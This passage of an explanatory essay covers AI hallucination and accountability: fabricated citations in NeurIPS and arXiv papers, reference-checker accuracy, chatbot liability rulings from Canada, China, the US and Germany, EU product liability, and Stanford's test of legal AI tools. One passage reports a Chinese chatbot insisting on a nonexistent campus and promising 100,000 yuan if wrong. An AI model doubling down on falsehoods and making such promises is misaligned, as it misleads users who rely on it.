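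Badalova and Mayr's test suggests that the program's warnings, at least, are far from that accurate. They tried five checkers on 104 references they had verified by hand. RefChecker caught 32 of the 33 bad references but also flagged 36 of the 71 good ones. HalluCiteChecker raised fewer false alarms (20) but caught only 18 bad references. Many of RefChecker's false alarms may have been minor warnings. *Does a Tool Result Carry More Authority Than Plain Text?* (2026) ran it on 26 of its own references and got 19 warnings, all about harmless differences such as a preprint that had since come out in a journal. *Hallucination Detector* (2026) describes another checker, which caught 94 of 100 known fabrications, but doesn't test it on genuine references, so its false-alarm rate is unknown.

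A plain chatbot can't replace these programs. *GhostCite* (2026) tested 13 language models on whether they could tell valid citations from invalid ones, and their average accuracy was 38%, worse than guessing.

### Why three to five reviewers missed them

The 100 known fabrications come from NeurIPS 2025. GPTZero, a company that sells AI-detection software, scanned 4,841 of the accepted papers, had people verify what its program flagged, and published a list of 100 citations in 53 papers. Ansari (2026), in *Compound Deception in Elite Peer Review*, sorted them by their most obvious fault:

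| Kind | Number | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Entirely invented | 66 | An article on avatars by "John Smith and Jane Doe" |
| Real and false details mixed | 27 | A real paper with two authors missing, one added and the wrong conference |
| Real identifier, wrong paper | 4 | An arXiv number that leads to a paper with another title and other authors |
| Unfinished template | 2 | A paper by "Firstname Lastname and Others" |
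| Plausible title that doesn't exist | 1 | An interpretability article credited to a researcher in that field |

Three to five experts reviewed each paper. Ansari suggests that they relied on quick checks, which the fabricated citations passed. The titles suited the subject, the author names were often familiar, and some links opened a real paper, though not the one cited. Ansari also reports that all 100 citations combined two kinds of fault, but the coding procedure assigned every citation two codes, so this result was almost inevitable.

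The simpler explanation is that nobody read the reference lists, since anyone who did would have noticed "Firstname Lastname". NeurIPS had told its reviewers to flag hallucinations that year, yet 76.7% of the reviewers surveyed for *GhostCite* did not thoroughly check references. Reviewers have little time to do so. NeurIPS received 21,575 submissions in 2025, more than twice as many as in 2020. If four reviewers each spent a minute on each of 50 references per paper, checking all the submissions would take about 72,000 hours. A program could scan them for about $860, at $0.04 a paper.

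The organisers said that wrong references do not necessarily invalidate a paper's content, since an author may only have asked a model to format a half-remembered citation (quoted in a sardonic blog post, *machine learning research is not serious research*, 2026). Ansari replies that a fabricated reference makes a paper appear to have support from earlier work that doesn't exist, and leaves readers nothing to trace. Both points seem right to me. An invented reference is good evidence that nobody checked the reference list, but much weaker evidence of problems with the experiments, so one bad entry doesn't justify Dietterich's statement that "we can't trust anything in the paper".

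### ACL rejects the paper

The Association for Computational Linguistics (ACL) penalises the paper. During final checks for its 2026 conference, an automated system flagged possible problems in accepted papers, and senior organisers confirmed by hand which references didn't exist. They then rejected over 100 papers. Their authors may resubmit them through the normal process.

ACL's rule applies whether a person or a model invented the reference, so the organisers had to prove only that the cited work doesn't exist. arXiv also has to show that the authors didn't check a model's output. ACL's penalty is milder too, since authors lose a publication and some months but can still publish other work. For one or two bad references, that seems more proportionate than a year's ban.

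However, the check came only after reviewers had spent time on the papers. ACL says it could use an automated system then because the papers no longer had to be anonymous. Authors could run such a check before submitting.

Catching fabricated references before publication still helps, because they tend to remain in papers afterwards. Zhao and colleagues tracked 2,241 bioRxiv preprints that had untraceable references through to their journal versions and found that 85.3% of the fabrications survived. Topaz told ThePrint that 98.4% of the papers his team had flagged had not been corrected.

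### Can arXiv enforce the ban?

Before the ban, arXiv's moderators already rejected some of the worst papers. By August 2025, the rate of fabricated references was 4.5 times as high in rejected papers as in accepted ones. But Zhao and colleagues, one of whom founded arXiv, estimate that 78.8% of non-existent references still got past moderation.

Reese Richardson, who studies research integrity at Northwestern University, doubts that arXiv can punish many of the authors responsible (*Ban for authors submitting AI content ‘welcome but unenforceable’*, Times Higher Education, 2026). Staff would have to judge every case and answer appeals, and if they pursued only a few, other authors would have little reason to change.

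Rough arithmetic supports him about the workload. arXiv received about 42,000 papers in October 2026, according to Times Higher Education's *Submissions to preprint server keep rising despite author cap* (2026), and RefChecker could scan them for about $1,700. Most of the work would be confirming the results. In *Testing Our Foundations* (2026), an audit of research on computing education, manual checks confirmed only 30 of 464 suspicious references as fabricated, or one in 15. Zhao and colleagues estimate that arXiv papers from August 2025 contained 3,353 fabricated references. At that rate, finding them all would mean examining about 52,000 suspicious references a month. At five minutes each, that would take 27 full-time staff.

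Fast reference checkers make arXiv's ban a more effective deterrent, even if arXiv catches few fabrications. Suppose one paper in 20 contains a fabrication and arXiv catches one in 50 of those, so an unchecked paper has a 1-in-1,000 chance of leading to a ban. If checking 50 references by hand takes 50 minutes, it is worth doing only for an author who would give up more than about 830 hours of work to avoid a ban. If a program cuts the check to five minutes, the threshold falls to about 83 hours, and many researchers would probably give up more than that to keep a year's access to arXiv.

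arXiv could do more by running a checker on every submission and showing the author the flagged references before a moderator sees the paper. Authors know their own sources and can dismiss false alarms quickly. Anyone who then left an invented reference in place would have no excuse.

One reply to Dietterich's thread predicted that arXiv would spare well-known researchers and punish people without connections. Dietterich agreed there could be biases, explained that a standard algorithm for detecting AI-written text selects papers for scrutiny, and invited researchers to study the process. Such an algorithm doesn't check whether references exist, and it may bring more scrutiny to people who used a chatbot only to improve their English.

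Anna Abalkina, a research-integrity specialist at the Free University of Berlin, supports the ban because it is aimed mainly at paper mills, businesses that produce papers for sale. But Zhao and colleagues found that most of the increase was in papers with only a few untraceable references, whose authors tended to have published less than others in their field. Because hallucinated references can trigger the ban, it will also catch inexperienced researchers who trusted a chatbot's suggestions. The peer-review requirement that follows the ban will be hardest on them, since they have the least practice at getting papers accepted.

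### Co-authors who did nothing wrong

Since every author is responsible for the whole paper, arXiv can ban someone who never worked on the reference list. The mathematician Alex Kontorovich asked Dietterich what would happen if a stranger put his name on an AI-written paper without telling him. Sigurðsson says in CERN Courier that joint responsibility applies only to people who agreed to be authors. Adding somebody without their knowledge is serious misconduct, which arXiv would generally refer to the institutions concerned. Another reply in the thread suggested that arXiv ask each listed author to confirm, which would prevent most such disputes.

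arXiv also makes an exception for collaborations with thousands of members. It would leave the collaboration to find and punish whoever posted the paper without clearance, though it might suspend that person as well.

Neither answer helps a student who agreed to be an author, ran the statistics and trusted a professor with the references. Banning the student too would give every author a reason to ask who checked the list. Zhao and colleagues did find lower rates of fabrication in larger teams, although those teams may differ in other ways. But five authors can't sensibly all check the same 50 references, and a student may lose a job over a year without arXiv, while a professor would barely be affected. If arXiv can look for the responsible member of a team of thousands, it could let a team of five state who checked the references, and then penalize that person most heavily.

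### Real papers that don't support the claim

These measures all address references to works that don't exist. Zhao and colleagues think authors more often cite a real work for a claim that isn't in it, as lawyers and research agents also do. RefChecker would pass such a reference, because the title, authors and year are all correct. The researchers who received 19 harmless warnings from RefChecker note in their paper that the check doesn't establish that every source supports the claims near it.

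arXiv's ban can rarely reach these citations either. Two experts may disagree about what a paper found, and a person can misread a paper without any help from a model, so the evidence will seldom be incontrovertible. An author who deletes an invented reference and puts in a real paper on the same topic, unread, is safe from the ban.

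## Air Canada's chatbot and who bears the loss from a wrong answer

Lawyers and scientists who use a chatbot's text are responsible for its errors because they put their names to it. A customer who asks a company's chatbot about a refund has not put their name to anything, but may still lose money if the answer is wrong. The best-known ruling on who should bear that loss came from a small-claims tribunal in British Columbia.

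### Moffatt v. Air Canada

The Civil Resolution Tribunal's *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024) sets out the facts. Jake Moffatt's grandmother died in Ontario on 11 November 2022. The same day, Moffatt went to Air Canada's website to book a flight from Vancouver to Toronto and asked its chatbot about bereavement fares, a discount for people travelling because of a death in the family. The chatbot answered that customers who had "already travelled" could apply for the reduced rate within 90 days of the ticket's date. The words "bereavement fares" in that answer linked to a page of the website stating that Air Canada did not accept requests after the trip.

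Moffatt also phoned the airline and learned that the reduced fare would be about C$380 each way. No evidence suggests that the agent mentioned when to apply for it. Moffatt bought two one-way tickets at the normal price and applied for the discount on 17 November. In February 2023 an Air Canada employee admitted that the chatbot had used "misleading words", but pointed to the link. The airline offered a C$200 coupon, and Moffatt claimed C$880.

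The tribunal member, Christopher Rivers, treated the claim as one of negligent misrepresentation. To win, Moffatt had to show that:

- Air Canada owed its customer a duty of care;
- its statement was untrue or misleading;
- it made the statement negligently;
- Moffatt reasonably relied on the statement;
- relying on it caused a loss.

According to the decision, Air Canada argued that it was not liable for information from its "agents, servants, or representatives", including a chatbot, but didn't explain why. Rivers said this implied that the chatbot was a separate legal entity, and people often repeat his description as if it were the airline's own claim. He called the argument "a remarkable submission", since the chatbot was part of the airline's website and the airline was responsible for everything there. Air Canada also relied on its contract terms, but he rejected that defence because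 the airline never supplied a copy of them.

Rivers awarded C$650.88 in damages, and Air Canada had to pay C$812.02 in total, including interest and fees. The damages are C$20 too low because Rivers made two mistakes in adding up the fares. The tickets cost C$1,640.36, not C$1,630.36, and one of the discounted fares should have come to C$464.23, not C$474.23. Moffatt had worked out the ticket total correctly, but Rivers replaced it with the wrong figure.

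### How much the decision counts

The Civil Resolution Tribunal has a mandate to resolve small claims quickly, cheaply and informally. Rivers decided the case from written submissions, without a hearing. Moffatt had no lawyer, and an employee represented Air Canada. Moffatt could enforce the order like a court order, but courts do not have to follow its reasoning. Five days after the decision, Hedley (2024) called it a low-level decision that analysed the problem rather superficially, in a message to other private-law scholars titled *Moffatt v. Air Canada, 2024 BCCRT 149*.

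The finding of negligence is the least supported part of the decision. Air Canada didn't tell the tribunal what kind of chatbot it used, so Rivers had little evidence beyond the wrong answer. An airline that could show how it tested its chatbot might have done better. The chatbot may not have been a language model, since Moffatt used it 19 days before OpenAI released ChatGPT. Sookman (2024), in *Moffatt v. Air Canada*, sees the decision as a small extension of earlier law about pre-programmed tools.

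### Why a customer need not check one page against another

Rivers wrote that Air Canada had not explained why its page on bereavement travel was "inherently more trustworthy" than its chatbot, or why customers should have to double-check one part of its website against another. Both carried the airline's authority, so a customer who opened the link would have found two contradictory rules and nothing to show which one the airline would follow.

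Air Canada could have made a better argument, that a careful customer would have opened the link because checking was worth more than the time it took. Suppose its chatbot gave a wrong answer about refunds 1% of the time, and opening the link exposed 90% of those errors. With C$650 at stake, opening it was worth about C$5.85. If reading the page took two minutes and Moffatt's time was worth C$20 an hour, checking cost him 67 cents.

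However, the airline could have checked the answer with far less work. If 10,000 customers a year each spend two minutes comparing the chatbot's answer with the website, they spend 333 hours in total. An employee who tests the chatbot every month on the 50 most common questions, at five minutes each, spends 50 hours a year and protects all 10,000 customers. The employee also knows which rule is right. So it makes sense to put the loss on the airline, even though each customer's check would have been worth the time.

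The same reasoning would not help a traveller who had asked ChatGPT about Air Canada's fares. OpenAI doesn't set those fares, the airline's own website is a better source, and Air Canada would have made no statement for the traveller to rely on. The reasoning also would not help a customer who had already read the correct rule, or who had coaxed the chatbot into the wrong answer.

An answer can also be too implausible to rely on. A 90-day refund window is believable, because shops offer similar terms. If the chatbot had promised to refund a hundred times the fare, a reasonable customer would have asked a person before spending money.

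### A chatbot that promised 100,000 yuan

A Chinese case involved an implausible promise by a general chatbot. A user, Liang, asked about a university, and the chatbot described a campus that did not exist. When Liang objected, the chatbot insisted it was right. According to City News Service's *AI chatbot promised user US$14,000. Court says it doesn't have to pay*, it promised 100,000 yuan if it was wrong and advised Liang to sue at the Hangzhou Internet Court. Liang sued there for 9,999 yuan and lost.

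The court held that an AI system has no legal capacity to make a promise, and that the company had not authorised this promise. Digital Watch's *Chinese court limits liability for AI hallucinations* reports that the judges classed the answers as a service, not a product, so Liang had to prove both fault and harm, and that they found neither. CTILS's *Chinese AI Service Provider Found Not Liable for Generating AI “Hallucinations”* (2026) adds that the company had met its duty of care by using accuracy measures common in the industry and warning users about errors. CTILS dates the judgment to December 2025, but Gowling WLG's *Hangzhou AI hallucination case* dates it to January 2026. Neither side appealed.

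The outcome seems right, since Liang found the correct information in official admissions documents and showed no real loss. But the standard of care is weak, because it gives a company that does what its competitors do little reason to do better, even when a better check is cheap.

### Walters v. OpenAI: a reader who did not believe the answer

Warnings also helped OpenAI in a Georgia defamation suit. Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Beats Defamation Lawsuit Over ChatGPT Hallucination* (2025) describes the suit as apparently the first of its kind over a chatbot's output. A journalist, Frederick Riehl, asked ChatGPT to summarise the complaint in another lawsuit. ChatGPT answered that the complaint accused Mark Walters, a radio host who had nothing to do with that lawsuit, of embezzling money from a gun-rights foundation.

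Judge Tracie Cason ruled for OpenAI on 19 May 2025. According to Loeb & Loeb's *Walters v. OpenAI, L.L.C* (2025), she gave three grounds:

- A reasonable reader in Riehl's position would not have taken the answer as a statement of fact. ChatGPT carries a general warning about mistakes, and it had also told Riehl that it could not open the link and that the complaint was too recent for its training data.
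- Walters had not shown that OpenAI was at fault. As a public figure, he had to prove "actual malice", meaning that the company knew the statement was false or recklessly ignored whether it was.
- Walters had not established a right to damages.

Riehl also admitted that he had not believed the answer. He had the complaint itself and found the mistake within an hour and a half.

OpenAI had taken a much broader position. Knowing Machines' *Walters v. OpenAI* reports that the company suggested its outputs are never really statements of fact, because they are "probabilistic". That reasoning would also cover weather forecasts, which people rely on because they are usually right. The ruling rests on what one well-informed reader saw and thought, so it doesn't need OpenAI's argument. An employer who asked about a job applicant might well have believed a similar answer if they had no specific warning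 and no document to check it against.

Another difference between the cases is that Moffatt lost money by acting on an answer he had read himself, while Walters never used the chatbot his case was about. A warning can protect somebody in Walters's position only if the person reading the answer heeds it, and experiments suggest that many readers don't.

### Starbuck v. Google: when the company has had notice

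Google relied on *Walters* when Robby Starbuck, a conservative activist, sued it in Delaware. His complaint lists 22 answers that Google's AI gave between August and October 2025, many of them accusing him of serious crimes. Google does not claim that the answers are true. On 24 July 2026, the Delaware Superior Court refused to dismiss the case (*Starbuck v. Google LLC*).

That ruling only lets the lawsuit continue. *Walters* also got past this stage (Gwinnett County Superior Court, 2025) but failed after the parties exchanged evidence. Judge Meghan Adams did not decide whether Google's warnings protect it, because she had no evidence of which users had seen which warning. She did point out that Delaware law, unlike the test Google drew from *Walters*, does not require proof that a reader believed the statement.

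Starbuck says he wrote to Google's legal department on 31 July and 12 August 2025, before any of the 22 answers. If the letters identified the false claims, the most important difference between the cases is that Google knew which claims to look for. Nobody at OpenAI could have known that ChatGPT would probably give Riehl a false answer about Walters.

Starbuck also alleges, based on what he says the AI told him, that it gave false statements about him to 2,843,917 users and that Google deliberately biased it against him. Adams accepted these allegations for now because a Delaware complaint need only describe something possible. But they deserve no more weight as evidence than ChatGPT's assurance to Mata's lawyer that *Varghese* was a real case.

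### Germany: the company's own words

German courts went further in 2026. On 28 May, LG München I (2026), a regional court in Munich, ruled against Google over AI Overviews, the summaries that appear above its search results. When someone typed the name of a Munich publishing business, Google's autocomplete suggested adding the German word for "scam". The overview then answered yes and described dishonest practices and subscription traps. It had mixed up the publisher with other companies. The first source it cited, an article by a law firm, did not mention the publisher.

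Under German case law, a search engine usually has to act on unlawful content only after someone has pointed out an obvious violation, because it can't examine the whole web. The Munich judges held that this protection does not cover an overview, for these reasons:

- Google's AI writes the text in its own words and structure, and here it made statements that appeared in none of the linked pages.
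- Google can compare an overview with the pages behind it without contacting anybody.
- People can search the web without overviews, so a duty to check them does not threaten search itself.
- The publisher could not have sued the linked websites, because they never made the false statements.

Google replied that users can follow the links and know not to trust AI blindly. The judges accepted that users could check, but held that this does not free a company from liability for what it states. They compared an overview to a newspaper headline that makes sense by itself, since German law already protects people against false headlines even when the article corrects them. They added that overviews would be much less useful if readers had to check every link. This last point seems especially strong, because Google offers overviews to save people that work.

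The court issued an injunction and did not award damages. Google can be fined up to €250,000 for each violation. Connor, a journalist at the broadcaster DW, reported that the ruling was not final and that Google planned to appeal.

Four days later, a Berlin court reached a different result in a trademark case. SKW Schwarz's *KI Flash* (2026) explains that Google's overviews had suggested cheaper imitations of a company's perfumes. The court saw the overviews as a way of presenting search results, not as Google's own advertising, partly because each statement matched a linked result. The rulings are compatible because both courts considered how users would understand the text, and the text in the Munich case went beyond its sources.

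The German case closest to *Moffatt* involved two doctors who are social media personalities and run a beauty-treatment company. The company's chatbot called them specialists in aesthetic medicine, and a consumer organisation sued. DLA Piper's *The emerging common law of chatbots* (2026) reports that the Higher Regional Court of Hamm rejected the argument that the chatbot was a third party and held the doctors responsible, regardless of the data behind its answers. The court allowed an appeal to Germany's highest civil court.

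DLA Piper found no similar American decision, but notes that a 2025 California law, AB 316, bars companies from arguing in their defense that an AI caused the harm autonomously. Companies can still argue that the harm was unforeseeable or that the other side was partly at fault, so a customer's failure to check the chatbot's answer could reduce an award in California.

### Terms of use and advertising

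The large AI companies' terms make users responsible for most of the checking. In 2025, OpenAI's terms required users to evaluate outputs for accuracy before using or sharing them, with human review where appropriate. Anthropic told users in its consumer terms not to rely on any output without independently confirming it. Google has told users not to rely on its generative AI for medical, legal or financial advice. In its October 2025 terms for the consumer version of Copilot, Microsoft described the product as "for entertainment purposes only" and advised against relying on it for anything important. Microsoft sells Copilot to businesses under separate terms.

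The advertising gives a different impression. When OpenAI launched GPT-5 in August 2025, it said the model put expert-level intelligence in everyone's hands and called it the company's best yet for health questions. People consult experts because they can't easily check the answers themselves. Whether such advertising is lawful is a matter for consumer regulators.

Terms of use give a company little protection against claims by people who never agreed to them, such as Walters or the Munich publisher. In a defamation case, a warning matters mainly as evidence of how a reader would have understood the answer. Terms can count as a contract between a company and its customer, but consumer law limits what they can exclude. *Moffatt* left this open because Air Canada did not produce its terms. Low, replying to Hedley, asked whether those terms would have survived scrutiny if used against a consumer.

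A specific warning beside the answer, such as "Confirm this on our bereavement page before you book", might have changed the result, because Moffatt would have had a harder time showing that his reliance was reasonable. A general notice that AI makes mistakes should count for much less when a company has put the chatbot on its website to answer this kind of question.

### The EU's new product liability rules

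Contract terms cannot exclude liability under the EU's revised Product Liability Directive, which applies to products that companies put on the market from 9 December 2026. Under it, someone harmed by a defective product does not have to prove that the manufacturer was careless. The 1985 directive left it unclear whether software was a product. The new one expressly covers software, including AI systems, whether it runs on a device or in the cloud. It excludes free and open-source software developed or supplied outside a commercial activity.

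The injured person must prove the defect, the damage and the causal link between them. If technical complexity makes that excessively difficult, a court can presume the defect or the causal link, provided the injured person shows that it is likely to exist. The company that makes the finished product is liable, and the developer of a defective component can be too, so a claim over a pharmacy's assistant might also be brought against the developer of the underlying model. According to the directive's preamble, warnings can't make an otherwise defective product safe.

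It covers only certain kinds of harm to individuals:

| Loss after a wrong answer | Does the directive cover this kind of loss? |
|---|---|
| A passenger pays C$650 too much for flights | No, the loss is purely financial |
| A child falls ill after taking the wrong dose | Yes |
| A false accusation damages someone's reputation | No, unless it causes a medically recognised psychological injury |
| A faulty command deletes family photos | Yes, as a loss of private data |
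| Bad advice ruins a machine used only at work | No |

Even in the rows marked yes, a claimant has to show that a wrong answer is a defect in the software. This is doubtful, because the preamble states that information is not a product and that the rules should not apply to the content of digital files such as e-books. In 2021, under the old directive, the EU's Court of Justice held that wrong advice in a newspaper column did not make the newspaper a defective product. The column had recommended applying grated horseradish to aching joints for two to five hours, when it should have said minutes, and a reader who followed the advice suffered a skin reaction.

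A chatbot differs from a newspaper because its function is to produce answers. The preamble also gives traffic data in a navigation system as an example of a digital service that can count as part of a product. A court therefore seems more likely to find a defect in a dose calculator that gives the wrong dose than in a general chatbot that repeats a mistaken article. Until courts decide such a case, it is uncertain whether wrong information by itself falls under the directive.

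### Who should bear the loss

Someone has to bear the loss from a wrong answer, whether or not the directive covers it. The case for making the designer pay is strongest when the answer concerns the designer's own business. Air Canada set the fare rules, put the chatbot on its website and could test it cheaply. In *You can't blame the AI*, Heaton (2026) summarises an essay by Bruce Schneier and Nathan Sanders, who argue that an AI agent acts for whoever deploys it and that a company would be liable if human writers had made the same errors.

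The designer also profits from the chatbot. Suppose each conversation saves an airline C$5 in staff time, and one in 1,000 costs a customer C$650. If the airline compensates customers, it pays an average of C$0.65 per conversation and still saves C$4.35. If one conversation in 100 goes wrong, compensation averages C$6.50, which is more than the airline saves, so it has to improve the chatbot or remove it. If customers bear the losses, the airline saves C$5 per conversation at either error rate and has no financial reason to find out which one its chatbot has.

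The model's developer usually can't check a particular airline's refund rules, but its fixes to the model help every product that uses it. If the application designer had to pay the customer first, and could then recover money from a developer that misdescribed the model, customers wouldn't have to work out whose error it was. A small business may still have little power to negotiate such a right with a large AI company.

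The case for leaving the loss with users is strongest when only they have the missing facts or when they ignore a clear sign of error. A passenger who gives the chatbot the wrong travel date should not expect the airline to pay. Users of a general chatbot also choose what to ask it, and OpenAI cannot test all of the millions of possible questions. The Hangzhou court was concerned that liability without fault could hinder innovation, and companies might respond to such liability by refusing many useful questions. Requiring proof of fault therefore seems reasonable for a user's own financial losses, as long as "fault" includes a company's failure to use a cheap and effective check.

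That argument is weaker when the answer harms someone else. Walters, Starbuck and the Munich publisher did not benefit from the answers about them and could not correct them. A company might reasonably escape damages for a falsehood it had no reason to expect, but it should stop repeating it after a complaint. The complaint has to reach someone who can act on it. When the publisher's lawyers emailed Google on 2 February 2026, Google replied that it could not process complaints sent to that address and referred the lawyers to an online form. They used the form, and on 24 February Google asked for more information.

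## Legal research tools sold as free of hallucinations

Customers have less reason to check a product's answers when the seller promises that they contain no errors. LexisNexis, which sells Lexis+ AI, and Thomson Reuters, which owns Westlaw, dominate American legal research. In 2023 and 2024, both companies made such promises about their new AI tools, which used retrieval-augmented generation to draw on cases, statutes or legal guides.

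### What the vendors promised

LexisNexis launched Lexis+ AI in October 2023 with a promise of "hallucination-free linked legal citations". Wellen's *How Lexis+ AI Delivers Hallucination-Free Linked Legal Citations* states the limits of that promise: "our promise is not perfection, but that all linked legal citations are hallucination-free". On this narrow reading, each link leads to a real document, but the document may not support the answer.

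The promise was about citations, but the launch announcement also made the broader claim of "accurate results in seconds". In the trade press, the headline of LawSites' *LexisNexis Rolls Out Lexis+ AI for General Availability, Promising Hallucination-Free Answers* (2023) extended the promise from citations to answers.

Other vendors made the broad promise themselves. Casetext, which Thomson Reuters bought in 2023, said its assistant CoCounsel "does not make up facts". Thomson Reuters said of its Westlaw tool, "We avoid [hallucinations] by relying on the trusted content within Westlaw". Mike Dahn, Westlaw's head of product management, said on a podcast that retrieval reduces hallucinations "to nearly zero". The longer quotation in LawSites' *Stanford Will Augment Its Study Finding That AI Legal Research Tools Hallucinate* (2024) suggests that he meant invented cases and statutes, but a lawyer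 could easily have taken him to mean that nearly every answer was right.

Magesh, Surani and colleagues point out in *Hallucination-Free?* (2025) that a tool could satisfy the narrow promise by answering every question with a link to *Brown v. Board of Education*. When they asked Lexis+ AI for notable opinions by Judge Luther A. Wilgarten, who never existed, it named a real case that another judge had decided.

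### How the Stanford test worked

Magesh and colleagues, most of them at Stanford, registered their questions publicly before running the test, so that they could not later pick the ones the tools got wrong. They used 202 questions of four kinds:

- 80 were general research questions, including some from practice papers for the bar exam.
- 70 depended on the place or date, for example because courts disagreed or had changed the law.
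- 22 contained a false premise. One asked for a case showing that a pedestrian can steal sunlight from solar panels.
- 30 asked for simple facts, such as who wrote an opinion.

The researchers put the questions to Lexis+ AI, Westlaw's AI-Assisted Research and Ask Practical Law AI, a Thomson Reuters tool that searches only articles and guides written by the company's lawyers. For comparison, they also asked GPT-4 without a search tool. All the answers date from March to May 2024.

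The researchers marked every answer by hand, looking both at whether it was right and at whether its sources supported it. Their own example is the question of whether the US Constitution protects a right to same-sex marriage:

| Answer | Class |
|---|---|
| Yes, citing *Obergefell v. Hodges*, which established the right | Accurate |
| Yes, with no citation | Incomplete |
| A refusal to answer | Incomplete |
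| Yes, citing *Miranda v. Arizona*, a case about police questioning | Hallucinated |
| No | Hallucinated |

Another marker re-marked 48 of the answers without seeing the original marks and agreed with 85% of those marks. That is good agreement for legal questions, but about one mark in seven was still open to dispute.

The last column below leaves out the incomplete answers and follows from the other three:

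| Tool | Accurate | Incomplete | Hallucinated | Hallucinated, leaving out incomplete answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lexis+ AI | 65% | 18% | 17% | 21% |
| Westlaw AI-Assisted Research | 42% | 25% | 33% | 44% |
| Ask Practical Law AI | 20% | 62% | 17% | 46% |

All three tools hallucinated less than GPT-4 overall, but Ask Practical Law AI did so mainly because it gave few complete answers. With 202 questions, chance could move the hallucination rates by five or six percentage points, which is too little to explain the gap between Lexis+ AI and Westlaw.

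Answer length could account for roughly half of that gap. Westlaw's answers averaged 350 words and those from Lexis+ AI 219, and longer answers have more room for errors. Assuming errors are spread evenly through the text, the rate for Lexis+ AI would rise from 17% to about 26% if its answers were as long as Westlaw's.

### Four ways that retrieval fails

Retrieval helps only if the search finds the right document and the model reads it correctly. In law, the document must also still be good law in the right place. The test produced an example of each failure, and an earlier trial showed what happens when the question itself is wrong:

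- **The search fetches the wrong document.** Asked about the "moral wrong doctrine", which concerns mistakes of fact in criminal cases, Lexis+ AI relied on a source that defined "moral turpitude". The two terms sound alike but are unrelated.
- **The model misreads a real case.** Westlaw's tool reported that a court had recognised players' rights in digital content they made in the game *Second Life*. The court had only described an announcement by the defendant, the company behind the game.
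- **The model accepts a false premise.** Asked why Justice Ginsburg dissented in *Obergefell*, Ask Practical Law AI explained that it was because of her views on international copyright. She had joined the majority, and the case had nothing to do with copyright.
- **The tool relies on overruled law.** Lexis+ AI described a California rule on searching cars as current and cited *People v. Lopez*, the case that had abolished the rule.

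The last answer satisfies the narrow promise, because *Lopez* exists and the link to it works. But a lawyer would have to read the case to learn that it held the opposite.

The tools hallucinated for different reasons. Poor retrieval contributed to 47% of Lexis+ AI's hallucinations and 20% of Westlaw's, while reasoning errors contributed to 28% of Lexis+ AI's and 61% of Westlaw's. Better search would therefore have helped Lexis+ AI more than Westlaw. Agreeing with the user's mistakes contributed to no more than 6% of hallucinations for any of the three tools. The Ginsburg question came from a trial run before the test, so it isn't in the results.

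Westlaw's tool also sometimes stated a rule from an overruled case without citing the case. Magesh and colleagues suspect that the tool added citations after writing the answer and left out any case that Westlaw had flagged as bad law. If so, this safeguard against bad citations also kept users from seeing evidence that the statement was wrong.

### The vendors' objections

Thomson Reuters objected first to the choice of product. The original version of the study, from May 2024, covered Ask Practical Law AI but not the Westlaw tool, and the company said that Practical Law was not meant for researching cases and statutes. The researchers replied that the company had refused three requests for access to the Westlaw tool. The complaint was still partly fair, because the study quoted Dahn's "nearly zero" against Practical Law when he had been talking about Westlaw. A law firm's head of knowledge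 services put the Ginsburg question to the Westlaw tool, which answered correctly.

Thomson Reuters then gave the researchers access to its Westlaw tool, and they added it to a new version of the paper dated 30 May 2024. The tool was accurate twice as often as Practical Law, but it also hallucinated about twice as often.

LexisNexis' chief product officer, Jeff Pfeifer, objected that the researchers had taken "a wider position on what constitutes a hallucination" and said that the company's own data showed a much lower rate. Meanwhile, the company was using the first version of the study to advertise against its rival, in *Stanford Study Finds Lexis+ AI Provides Accurate Responses*. Magesh and colleagues answer that a real case cited for something it doesn't support may be more dangerous than an invented one, because it is harder to spot. Dahn (2024) came close to conceding this point for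 Thomson Reuters in *How Harmful Are Errors in AI Research Results?*, where he preferred the word "errors" because customers care at least as much about wrong statements from real cases as about fabrications.

The most substantial objection was that the questions were unrepresentative. Thomson Reuters replied that the updated study included types of question that customers rarely or never ask. The company put the Westlaw tool's accuracy at about 90% in its own tests, which used hundreds of real research questions. Two lawyers graded each answer, and a more senior lawyer settled disagreements.

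Magesh and colleagues accept that their figures don't estimate the error rate in everyday use. They chose hard questions because those are the ones lawyers most need to research, and only the vendors know what customers usually ask. They also found high hallucination rates on general research questions, but the tools were most accurate on the odd-looking questions with false premises.

A law firm should not have expected 33% of its own answers to be wrong. But the company's own figure of 90% accuracy contradicts any claim that the tool avoids errors. Customers had asked the tool over 1.5 million questions by August 2024, so at that rate about 150,000 answers contained inaccuracies.

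LexisNexis also said it had released an improved version of Lexis+ AI in late April 2024, just after the researchers finished their testing. The researchers acknowledge that their results don't cover the new version.

Dahn also argued that errors do little harm if lawyers read the cited cases, as they must anyway before filing. Even at an error rate of 1%, he wrote, lawyers would have to check every answer. This is sound advice, but a buyer who had read only that the tool avoided hallucinations would not have expected to need it. Westlaw's tool did carry a notice that it "can occasionally produce inaccuracies".

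### Where these products stand now

The Stanford figures describe products from the spring of 2024, but people still use them as if they were current. In June 2026, UNC Law Library said that legal research systems hallucinate at rates of 17% to 33%. LLRX's *“Hallucinations” by West & Lexis AI?* (2026) includes the caveat that the study tested neither Thomson Reuters's newer CoCounsel product nor LexisNexis's Protégé.

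In a newer independent test, *VLAIR* (2025), the testing company Vals AI asked three legal products (Alexi, Counsel Stack and Midpage), ChatGPT and a group of lawyers 200 questions on American law. Half of the score was for accuracy, which required a substantively correct answer with nothing incorrect in it. According to LawSites' *Vals AI’s Latest Benchmark Finds Legal and General AI Now Outperform Lawyers* (2025), all four AI products scored within four points of one another. Alexi (2025) reported in a press release that its accuracy was 80%, compared with 71% for the lawyers.

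That is a good result for AI, but if the 80% is a share of answers, one in five contained an error. The small gap between ChatGPT and the specialised products suggests that access to a legal database no longer guarantees a large advantage.

The test doesn't show how the largest vendors compare, because all the market leaders were missing, according to Legal IT Insider's *Vals AI’s benchmarking report for legal research is out*. Artificial Lawyer's *Vals Legal AI Research Eval* (2025) reports that at least one big vendor joined the test but kept its scores private. When vendors can withdraw after seeing their scores, the published scores will tend to be the better ones.

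### United States v. Farris

The Sixth Circuit's April 2026 decision in *United States v. Farris* gives some evidence about a leading product. The judges examined two briefs by Steven Howe, the court-appointed lawyer of a man appealing his sentence for drug crimes. They first became suspicious because the main brief's file name was "CoCounsel Skill Results".

Every authority the judges questioned was real, but three quotations did not appear in their sources. The briefs also misrepresented two cases. They said the court had reversed an increased sentence in one, but the court had upheld it. They cited the other as if nobody had shown that the defendant directed anyone, although the defendant had conceded doing so.

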